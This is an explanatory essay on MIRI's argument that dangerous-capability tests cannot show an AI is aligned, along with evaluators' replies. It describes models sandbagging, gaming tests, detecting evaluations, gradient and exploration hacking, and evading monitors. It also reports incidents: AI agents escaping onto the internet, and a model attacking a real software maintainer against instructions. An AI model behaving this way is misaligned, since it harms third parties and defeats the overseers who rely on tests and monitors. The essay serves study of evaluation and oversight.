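# MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky on why dangerous-capability evaluations do not address alignment

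## What dangerous-capability evaluations are, and what MIRI has said about them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The large AI developers run these tests on their new models and have published policies that tie the results to safeguards. Outside groups also run them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such groups, while doubts remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

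The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that dangerous-capability evaluations do not help solve the central problem of AI safety, which is alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, including in new situations. MIRI worries most about aligning superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive abilities. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, think that nobody knows how to do this and that building such a system anyway would very likely kill everyone.

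### "Can it?" and "would it?"

In a hacking test, evaluators might place a model on an isolated network and instruct it to break into a server with a security flaw and copy a hidden file. If it succeeds, they have measured a capability, which is something the model is able to do. Because they ordered the attack, they have learned very little about the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when left to choose. A customer might later ask the same model to repair a billing program when the quickest way to finish is to break into another company's server. The hacking score does not settle whether the model would do that, because a model that hacks very well may be less inclined to hack unasked than a mediocre one.

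Events in 2026 showed that this distinction can matter in practice. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's systems onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI could have learned from a capability score that its agents were able to do this, but not that they would.

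In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart use "propensities" for the objectives and drives that a system may develop during training. They call a system aligned if its propensities would not lead it to cause harm, even in novel situations. This is a more demanding standard than good behaviour in the situations someone has tried.

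Developers do test propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and distinguishes this from tests of specific capabilities. In one of its examples, a user wants the right dose of a drug, and the evaluators check whether the model handled the request well, not how much pharmacology it knows. An objection to one kind of evaluation therefore may not apply to the other. However, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She added that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

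### How an evaluation runs

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the procedure that the main developers' safety plans have in common. With the comparison against a threshold spelled out as a step of its own, it goes like this for a model that already exists:

1. Evaluators choose a threat, a route by which the system could cause serious harm. A criminal group might use the model to shut down a power company's network, for instance.
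2. They design a proxy task. Nobody can let a model loose on a real power company, so the evaluators build a stand-in that should require the same skills, such as the isolated server above.
3. They elicit the model's best performance. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, by rewording the instructions, giving it better tools or training it further on the task. A careless attempt makes the model look weaker than it is.
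4. They compare the result with a threshold, ideally one that the developer fixed in advance.
5. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer acts. It may withhold the model from release, or halt training until it has dealt with the risk.

In a "human uplift" study, evaluators measure how much the model helps a person with a harmful task. This is the natural design when the concern is a human attacker using an AI assistant.

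When a model fails the proxy task, it triggers no action, and the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference usually goes unstated.

Developers also want warning about models they have not built yet. A model's abilities come from training rather than being written in by hand, so developers often discover what it can do only by trying it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called predicting a model's capabilities a "fun guessing game". But some models may be dangerous merely to create, since thieves could steal a poorly guarded one, and one that could break out of its containment might act on its own. In those cases, it would be too late to discover the dangerous ability in the finished model.

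Evaluators therefore look in today's models for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The steps are much the same, except that the proxy task now stands in for the precursor, and the developer is supposed to stop when the precursor appears and not resume until sufficient precautions are in place. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which the test triggers a warning and the level at which the model is dangerous. It has to be wide enough that development does not cross it between one round of testing and the next.

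If anything makes these evaluations binding, it is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties test results to safeguards or pauses. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Chris Painter is policy director of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that develops tests for dangerous capabilities. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he described the frameworks as conditional red lines. A company states in advance that if its models reach a certain capability, it will put stronger security or safety measures in place.

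Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a stricter description in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a company may move to more powerful models only if its evaluations show that doing so is appropriate. Under Painter's description, a company that triggers a test can continue once it adds more safeguards, whereas under Hubinger's it must stop scaling, at least for a time. Both schemes rely on measured results, so neither can respond to a danger that the evaluations miss.

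### MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares

MIRI is older than dangerous-capability evaluations. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It spent years building a community around existential risk. In 2013 it began theoretical work that it called Agent Foundations, and in 2017 it began a programme with more engineering, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". This history comes from MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, in which its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. The policy goal is an international agreement to halt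 progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The change was real but small at first. The communications team had two members at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. MIRI also has a Technical Governance Team, which writes papers on regulation and verification for more technical readers. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists six new papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Yudkowsky and Soares reached a far larger public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has not softened his view since. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

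*The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing statement of its position, presents its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build it this decade. Anyone who believes that will find most safety measures inadequate, but would not necessarily consider evaluations useless, and MIRI's people have mostly not called them useless.

### The written record on evaluations

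*If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, a news article about the book in The Decoder, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that everything short of total prohibition, including model evaluations, is "meaningless". The word is the outlet's, and the Yudkowsky remark it quotes does not mention evaluations. In that remark, he said that success for the book would be an effective treaty to shut AI down, and he called anything less "a sad little consolation prize".

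Soares gave the earliest explicit verdict, and it was mild. At the end of October 2023, the British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit and had asked seven companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, including "model evaluations and red teaming" (red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares wrote that evaluations "are at least harmless" and can be actively useful in the right circumstance. He thought their main value was that "they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown is necessary". He also thought they might slow the race between developers a little, but he asked what anyone planned to do once a test triggered.

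He objected to the policies around the tests. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote, and he would have given every company an F, though he thought Anthropic's policy was the best of them. He agreed that writing down conditions for a pause was a good first step, but he wanted developers to stay where they are by default and go further only if they have a strong reason. In his view, they currently go further until they meet some vaguely worded condition for stopping.

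A less noticed passage in the same post comes closer to the claim people attribute to MIRI. Soares explained that he had left alignment research off his list of priorities for governments because he doubted that "the relevant actors" (companies and regulators) "will be able to evaluate alignment progress". He did not object to measuring capabilities.

Bourgon wrote in his strategy update of January 2024 that MIRI sees alignment research to date "as mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties", or else as assuming those difficulties away. He judged that this research, including MIRI's own, had made little progress. He was summing up points from essays that MIRI published in 2021 and 2022, before the first of the developers' frameworks existed. The "orthogonal" line is the one that sounds most like a dismissal of capability evaluations, but the update never discusses them.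 One may reasonably infer that MIRI would put them among the orthogonal topics, but Bourgon doesn't say so. His closest remark is a footnote saying that regulators may have a hard time telling when it has become safe to move forward.

In another footnote, Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the overall choice to put communications and policy ahead of research. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term, and she wanted it to shift towards technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. She would have addressed scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, with empirical arguments where possible, because she did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years. She also named the open question of "how to regulate using metrics" as a priority for the next year or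 two. This is close to the question of what evaluations are good for, and she published on it ten months later.

In between, in May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote its *2024 Communications Strategy*. She said the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The document doesn't mention evaluations either, but it lists demonstrations among the things her team would not be doing. Duleba wrote that the capabilities that most concern MIRI can't really be shown in a demo, and "by the time they can, it will be too late".

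Although demos are meant to persuade an audience and evaluations to find something out, part of Duleba's reasoning about demos also applies to evaluations. If an ability cannot be demonstrated safely, evaluators cannot safely wait for it to appear before measuring it. But in her next sentence, Duleba supported other people's efforts to demonstrate "intermediate or precursor capabilities", and the forward-looking evaluations are designed to detect precursors.

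In November 2024, the governance researchers Barnett and Thiergart explicitly warned in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations "should not provide a false sense of security". They repeated the phrase in their December paper, where they argued that failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability cannot prove its absence. But they also advised in the first paper that evaluations should probably go ahead even where nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. In the second, they called evaluations valuable tools and objected to relying on them as the main way of ensuring safety.

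Yudkowsky, the person most often associated with the view, has written little that directly addresses capability evaluations. He came closest in an August 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *The Problem*. He complained that when he raises the "first critical try", people usually deny that there is any such thing "because we can test in advance". He answered that developers run these tests while they can still observe and survive a failure, but the results have to hold for systems whose failure would kill them. He doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions worked out under the first condition would hold under the second, and two-thirds would not be enough.

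The tests he had in mind were tests of alignment techniques. The exchange did not cover tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can design a virus, so Yudkowsky's opinion of those evaluations has to be inferred from his general argument about alignment.

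## MIRI's argument that capability tests cannot show an AI is safe

No single MIRI text sets out the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Soares have written mostly about alignment, and Barnett and Thiergart about measurement. Together, their writings make four claims: finding a danger does not remove it, good behaviour from an AI that cannot take over is little evidence of how one that can will behave, a model's failure on a test does not show that it lacks the ability, and warning signs may come too late or not at all. Each claim needs its own premise, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

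### Finding a danger does not remove it

Suppose an evaluation correctly shows that a model could shut down a country's power grid. The developer then knows that the model is dangerous, but not how to build an equally capable model that would never do so. In *The Problem*, MIRI says that identifying a dangerous system "doesn't put us in a position to make that system safe".

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to reading a model's internal computations, which would be a much better check than a capability test. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in 2022 and later revised, he imagines that researchers can do this and see that a model is planning to kill people. They would know not to run that model, but they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one without such plans, and a less careful company might build a dangerous one two years later.

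If a detector finds bad intentions in a model, the developer could keep training the model until the detector no longer raises an alarm. Yudkowsky expects this to make the detector unreliable, because the training favours models whose bad intentions the detector misses as well as models with fewer bad intentions.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. When critics said the submersible's carbon-fibre hull would fail, OceanGate pointed to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more dives and then imploded in June 2023, killing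 everyone aboard.

OceanGate's sensors did pick up the damage, and the company could have saved those people by cancelling the next dive, even without knowing how to repair the hull. The comparison therefore doesn't show that detection is useless. An AI developer can also stop, so MIRI's claim needs two premises: that nobody knows how to correct a misaligned AI, and that one developer's decision to stop would not stop the others. If governments could enforce a halt everywhere, the second premise would fail, and a test that revealed the danger in time would be very useful. This fits Soares's view that the main value of evaluations is to make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

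### Good behaviour from an AI that cannot take over

Developers could also test what a model tends to do, but Yudkowsky's point about the "first critical try" applies to those tests too. He defines this try in the 2022 text of *AGI Ruin* as the first time anyone runs an AI at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. Researchers have to train and test before then, in safe conditions, and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.

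Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change a distributional shift, meaning that a system meets situations unlike those in its training. The online essay *IABIED Book Review* describes a small real example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" had led to the same behaviour, so scores from those levels could not show which the AI had learned.

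Those researchers could discover the mistake by moving the coin. The equivalent test for a superintelligence would be to give it a real opportunity to take over and see whether it did. MIRI compares any weaker test to giving people power in a board game, where they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about a co-worker called Bob in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the book. Before making Bob dictator of a country, you could make him the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, so he has good reason to behave well in the town whatever he means to do later. The book makes the same distinction between before and after, in a passage quoted in the discussion thread *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. At first the AI can neither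 kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, but later it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

Evaluators could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI gullible enough to believe this is not the AI anyone needs to worry about. Being told that you have a weapon also differs from having built one and understood it in detail. Evaluators might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes smarter, and the first real test of that theory would be the critical try.

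Some problems may also be absent from the systems that researchers can safely study. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem appears about midway among the alignment problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their testers. That fraction is a placeholder, but any problem that appears after deception does will appear when test results are hardest to trust.

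Yudkowsky grants that researchers could cause some of these later problems early, in the laboratory. He thinks this helps only to the extent that they foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear.

In the *Non review* thread, an alignment researcher objected that there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last, and that they would run a real town and then a province before anyone gave them a country. The researcher thought it very unlikely that they would all hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected failures to show up and grow, and argued that if disaster came anyway, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". Others answered that developers could correct every failure they saw and still miss the one that appears only when a takeover would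 work.

Another commenter raised a simpler objection, which I find harder to dismiss on MIRI's behalf: a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The before-and-after argument shows that alignment must carry over to untested conditions, but not that it will probably fail to. To conclude that it will probably fail, MIRI also needs the premise that current training shapes a system's visible behaviour without reliably determining its goals. Yudkowsky asserts this in the revised *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that developers have no general way to give a system particular inner properties or to verify that it has them.

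### A failed test does not show inability

The argument so far has assumed that capability scores are accurate, but Barnett and Thiergart trust them only to show what a model can do, not what it can't. If a model fails to break into a server, the evaluators have learned that their methods did not get it to succeed, but some other method might.

This can be put as an inequality. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be a model's scores on the same task under n different methods of elicitation, and let C be the best score that any method could produce. Leaving chance variation aside, the evaluators know that

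C ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Capability tests give a lower bound on an AI's ability, never an upper bound. A new elicitation method can raise the best measured result, but however many methods evaluators try, they don't learn how close that result is to the AI's full ability. The argument depends on Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything the AI can do.

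Their main example is how well OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from 2024, the model exploited only 5% of these flaws. Later that year, Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

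Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could exploit 20% of the flaws, a threshold invented here for illustration. The first result is a quarter of that threshold, so the developer would have cleared the model. The second is more than three times the threshold, so the developer would have had to add the safeguards. Nobody had retrained the model between the tests, so anyone who released it after the first would have released the ability measured in the second.

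This example shows that a low score can badly understate a model's ability even when the model is not trying to hide anything. It does not show how often evaluators miss this much, and other researchers did find the ability in this case. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a skill it lacks from the material in front of it while it works, a process called in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might therefore still complete the whole task.

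Even the lower bound is exact only for the tasks in the test. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, evaluators can expect about 60% on further questions from that set. Real attackers choose their own targets and methods, and may do considerably better with the model.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators can try to prevent this by training the model on the task, but Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators would have no training examples for skills beyond human ability.

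### Warning signs that come too late

Tests for precursor capabilities give a warning only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for a test to catch it.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer tests its models at every fourfold increase in the computing power used for training. The model at 1 unit passes, so the next test is due at 4 units. The precursor appears at 1.5 units and the dangerous ability at 3. The developer has therefore built a dangerous model before the next test, without detecting the precursor that would have warned of it.

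Testing at every doubling would solve this, because the test at 2 units falls between the precursor and the danger. If the precursor appears at P units and the danger at D, a test is certain to fall between them only if computing power grows by no more than a factor of D/P between tests, which is 2 in the example. But if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, D/P is 1, and no testing schedule gives any warning. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen if some third factor produces both abilities. A developer would also have to know D/P in advance to choose a safe schedule, and it has no way to find out.

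Computing power is an incomplete measure of a model's abilities, because better algorithms or better scaffolding, like that which greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, can improve them without more computing power being used in training. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discuss a safety buffer explicitly, and Barnett and Thiergart say that OpenAI's relies on one implicitly.

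A missed warning matters less when the danger is human misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. If the model is misaligned, waiting to test the finished model may be too late.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. They also doubt that people would act on warnings if they came, because they expect each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem familiar. Better tests would not change this prediction much, since it is about how people react.

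### What developers would have to justify

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart turn these difficulties into a list of assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. Three of these assumptions concern existing models.

| Assumption | If the danger is human misuse | If the danger is an AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | They must find every route that an attacker could find | The AI may notice routes that no human would |
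| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | They must understand the threat as well as an attacker does | The AI may succeed by an inhuman method that doesn't need the tested skill |
| Evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | They must get more out of the model than an attacker could | They must get close to the model's true limit |

Forecasts about future models rest on seven assumptions:

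1. Evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next generation of models.
2. Their proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
3. The dangerous ability cannot develop without the precursor.
4. Evaluators have fully elicited the precursor.
5. The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough, and tests frequent enough, to catch the precursor in time.
6. Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and algorithms.
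7. Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart are most hopeful about the sixth, which developers could help satisfy by reporting honestly what goes into their models. They say nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the third or the fifth. A good record of past forecasts could support the seventh, but no such record exists, and there may be few model generations left in which to build one.

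Misuse is easier to handle because the evaluators are competing with other people and can give themselves an advantage. They can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If the evaluators still cannot make it do harm, an attacker with fewer resources probably can't either. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. The advantage may also be too small against a government with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart consider misuse testing sound in principle, but think current evaluations are very likely to miss important threats or abilities.

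When an AI acts on its own, evaluators have to elicit whatever capabilities it could use by itself, rather than outdo a human opponent, and they don't know what those capabilities are.

Barnett and Thiergart still see several uses for evaluations. If a model carries out a hack in testing, that is firm evidence that developers need protections against at least that level of ability. Tests can also show how abilities develop as models grow, and give early notice of which jobs AI may automate. They give governments shared facts for debate, and a worrying result can build support for restrictions. In the December paper, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken", which is a different use from treating a pass as permission to continue.

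### How much depends on superintelligence

The two claims about measurement hold for any behavioural test. Even a model with no goals of its own, used by an ordinary criminal, can have abilities that evaluators failed to elicit, and new ones can emerge between two rounds of testing. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should still accept both claims. But on their own they support only wider safety margins, more thorough testing and better security.

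The claims about repair and about untested conditions also apply to ordinary engineering. Engineers know that finding a fault doesn't fix it, and that a product can pass its tests and fail in use. They mostly cope because they can withdraw the product and try again. MIRI's version rules out trying again, which assumes an AI that could defeat humanity and would conceal its intentions until it could. Capability scores would also be much less useful as a lower bound on the danger of such an AI, because, as MIRI's *AGI Ruin* warns, it could deceive its testers about how intelligent it is.

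The speed of progress also matters. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* objected that its conclusions depend on a very fast transition to superintelligence, and would have been less critical of the weaker claim that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival is uncertain. Yudkowsky does think that rapid gains are likely and could simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. If developers had several years with systems just short of the dangerous level, they could study and correct many more failures. They would still face the critical try, but with evidence from systems much closer to the dangerous one.

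## Evaluation researchers' replies on what tests can show

Some people who build dangerous-capability evaluations accepted part of this argument before MIRI's governance researchers published it. Beth Barnes and Evan Hubinger both explained in 2023 that testing what a model can do does not test its alignment. They still value these tests more than MIRI does. Paul Christiano thinks researchers can learn more before the first critical try than Yudkowsky believes.

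### Safe because it can't, or safe because it won't

Barnes founded METR, which began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. In 2023 the team was testing whether a language model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one trial, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to search a program file for a particular setting. The search found nothing, but the model reported matches and wrote a summary of them. Barnes thought a model this confused was no threat to humanity. It hadn't refused the task, so it was safe because it lacked ability rather than because it had good values, and testing its alignment would have been irrelevant.

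She expected this reason for confidence to be temporary. Once a model could do these things, its developer would have to show that it wouldn't, and evaluators would face the harder questions of whether they had tried every relevant situation and whether the model was behaving well only until it had an opportunity to misbehave. She hoped to delay those questions a little longer by checking whether a model had the abilities it would need to deceive anyone, such as planning several steps ahead before answering.

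Hubinger sketched a decision rule along the same lines in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), as a simplified example:

1. Use capability tests to forecast whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it couldn't, train it.
2. If it could, test whether it would try. Train it only if the results give confidence that it won't.
3. Otherwise, train nothing larger.

He thought most models of the time were still at step 1. MIRI could accept this division of labour but object that nobody knows how to carry out step 2. Hubinger agrees that nobody does yet, and calls it a critical open problem. On this point, the two sides mostly differ over whether a developer would stop at step 3, which is a question about companies and governments rather than tests.

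METR's later work already relies less on showing that models are unable to cause harm. METR (2026) asked whether harmful actions could succeed despite a company's safeguards. The most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The monitoring systems that companies used caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and models could disable or fool some of them. This evidence supports the claim that monitoring can catch models when they misbehave, but it doesn't show that the models are aligned. It also becomes weaker if developers train their models against the monitor, a problem Yudkowsky warned about for detectors in general.

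### Learning from weaker systems

In June 2022 Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and a longer list of disagreements. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He complained that Yudkowsky often slides from the first claim to the second. He argued that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to work on, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they could not yet meet.

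Christiano also doubted that deception hides as much as Yudkowsky thinks. Researchers, he replied, can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die of that failure, and the problems it was hiding make no difference. If they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them. The chance of success is then

P(solve deception) × P(solve the rest, given honest evidence),

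and the fact that deception would have hidden the other problems doesn't lower either factor. Yudkowsky could still answer that solving deception may take most of the available time.

Christiano pointed out that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training works against any AI that hides its abilities. Developers should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design technology that would overpower humanity. This is a good reason to expect tests to reveal precursors of dangerous abilities, but we can learn little from it about an AI's motives. Christiano accepted that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence, which is the same problem as with Bob, the mock dictator of a town.

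He also conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He concluded that the critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

The two also disagree about how big the jump to dangerous systems will be. Christiano saw no reason to expect developers to carry an alignment method from a weak system to a vastly stronger one in a single step, since they could keep training as intelligence rose. A writer who reassessed *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong in 2026 argued that alignment methods have to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5, rather than straight from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. The writer added that the sharp jump Yudkowsky expected had not come, although AI models were already doing much of the work in AI research.

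Commenters were not persuaded. One answered that every small step also produces a more capable opponent, and that getting a bit further does not save anyone who eventually meets an AI that can get around all the defences. Another said that developers had less reason with each new model to be confident it was aligned, because their checks rely on the models being unable to hide bad intentions.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties of alignment need be insoluble, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks humanity will face the critical try with poor early methods. He compares these to the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades, until researchers found that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), worked far better.

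AI progress up to 2026 has been gradual, which supports Christiano's view that capabilities advance in small steps. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because small steps help only if failures are visible at each step.

### Can further training expose hidden abilities?

Hubinger's most useful contribution is to explain the assumptions behind each kind of evaluation. The kinds differ mainly in what evaluators do to the model before scoring it.

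| Method | What evaluators must assume | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model, with no extra training | The model is not gaming the test | Ability or alignment, but unreliably in advanced models |
| Reward the model for success at the task (reinforcement learning) | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn the reward | Mainly ability |
| Train it on examples of the same kind as the test questions | The model cannot manipulate how training changes it | Ability |
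| Study its internal workings | Nobody knows yet | Possibly alignment |

Evaluators can write a large set of questions about biological weapons, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If the model deliberately gives wrong answers, training pushes it towards right ones. To keep its knowledge hidden, it would have to predict how training will change its network and steer the result, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. He thinks this is so hard that evaluators can probably trust the method until models are well beyond human ability, unless someone gives a model direct access to its own weights.

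The same procedure would spoil a test of alignment. If evaluators train a model to refuse bribes and it then refuses one, they learn that it can refuse, but not what it would have done without the training. If they skip the training, a deceptive model can act well during the test. Hubinger thinks such a model would eventually be better at recognising tests than evaluators are at disguising them. It could behave well by default and wait for proof that the situation is real. In an example he credits to Christiano, the proof is the factors of an enormous number that the evaluators cannot factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, and the evaluators could not fake them.

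Evaluators also can't always train a model on examples, because for many tasks people can recognise success but can't produce it. They have to use rewards instead. A model could defeat this by never attempting the successful action, which leaves nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. He proposes training on weak human examples first and then rewarding stronger performances, but concedes that this works only while the model can't tell which cases humans can demonstrate.

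Hubinger had therefore largely granted, a year earlier, Barnett and Thiergart's objection that evaluators have no examples of abilities beyond human level. They still disagree about the method's scope. Training should expose a model that hides ordinary hacking skills, because human experts can demonstrate those. It gives much less assurance about an AI that invents a form of attack no human knows.

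People debating Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy on LessWrong had a similar exchange about safety buffers. A defender of the policy called missed warnings an engineering problem, since evaluators can make a test as sensitive as they like. A critic answered that one model will still be the first to cross the line, and that it's better for this to happen in a laboratory already taking the stricter precautions. If Anthropic's researchers put a 10% chance on the next fourfold increase in scale crossing the line, they would still have to decide whether to proceed. More sensitive tests would give an earlier warning but wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. The defender was more worried about how companies would know that their models were safe once the models had dangerous abilities.

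Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, described an "evals gap" between the evaluations that important decisions require and those available. He regards most existing tests as spot checks because they cover only a few of the ways harm could occur. One good set of tests can take a small research team months. Even SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, turned out to contain a significant number that were unsolvable or badly specified. Hobbhahn expected the gap to grow unless people put more effort into evaluations, because more capable models can do more things that need testing.

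A sceptic asked him why adequate evaluations should be possible even in principle. Hobbhahn gave up on strict guarantees and argued for forecasts. Let C again be a model's best possible score. Nobody can prove that C is below some limit u, but evaluators might estimate a u for which

P(C ≤ u) = 0.95,

assuming, say, that a determined group spends $1 million over the next few years on getting more out of the model. The developer would then act if u crossed the danger threshold, even if the measured score was well below it. In the case of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores, a useful forecast from the first result would have had to allow for the far higher second one.

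This addresses the claim that a failed test proves nothing, because it turns "we could not make it do this" into an estimate that researchers can check against later results. It still needs the record of successful forecasts that Barnett and Thiergart say is missing, and even a very good estimate would cover only ability. Hobbhahn himself treats evaluations as one layer of protection among several.

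### Testing what models choose to do

Evaluators have since begun to test propensity directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. It warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this. This warning is close to MIRI's own view. UK AISI reported that in later tests the Anthropic models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 didn't spontaneously attempt sabotage either, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

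Much stronger evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when the institute was running a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model had permission to attack a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

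During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. In a simulation, they restarted the task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm someone and was out of bounds, but with 16 edits it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

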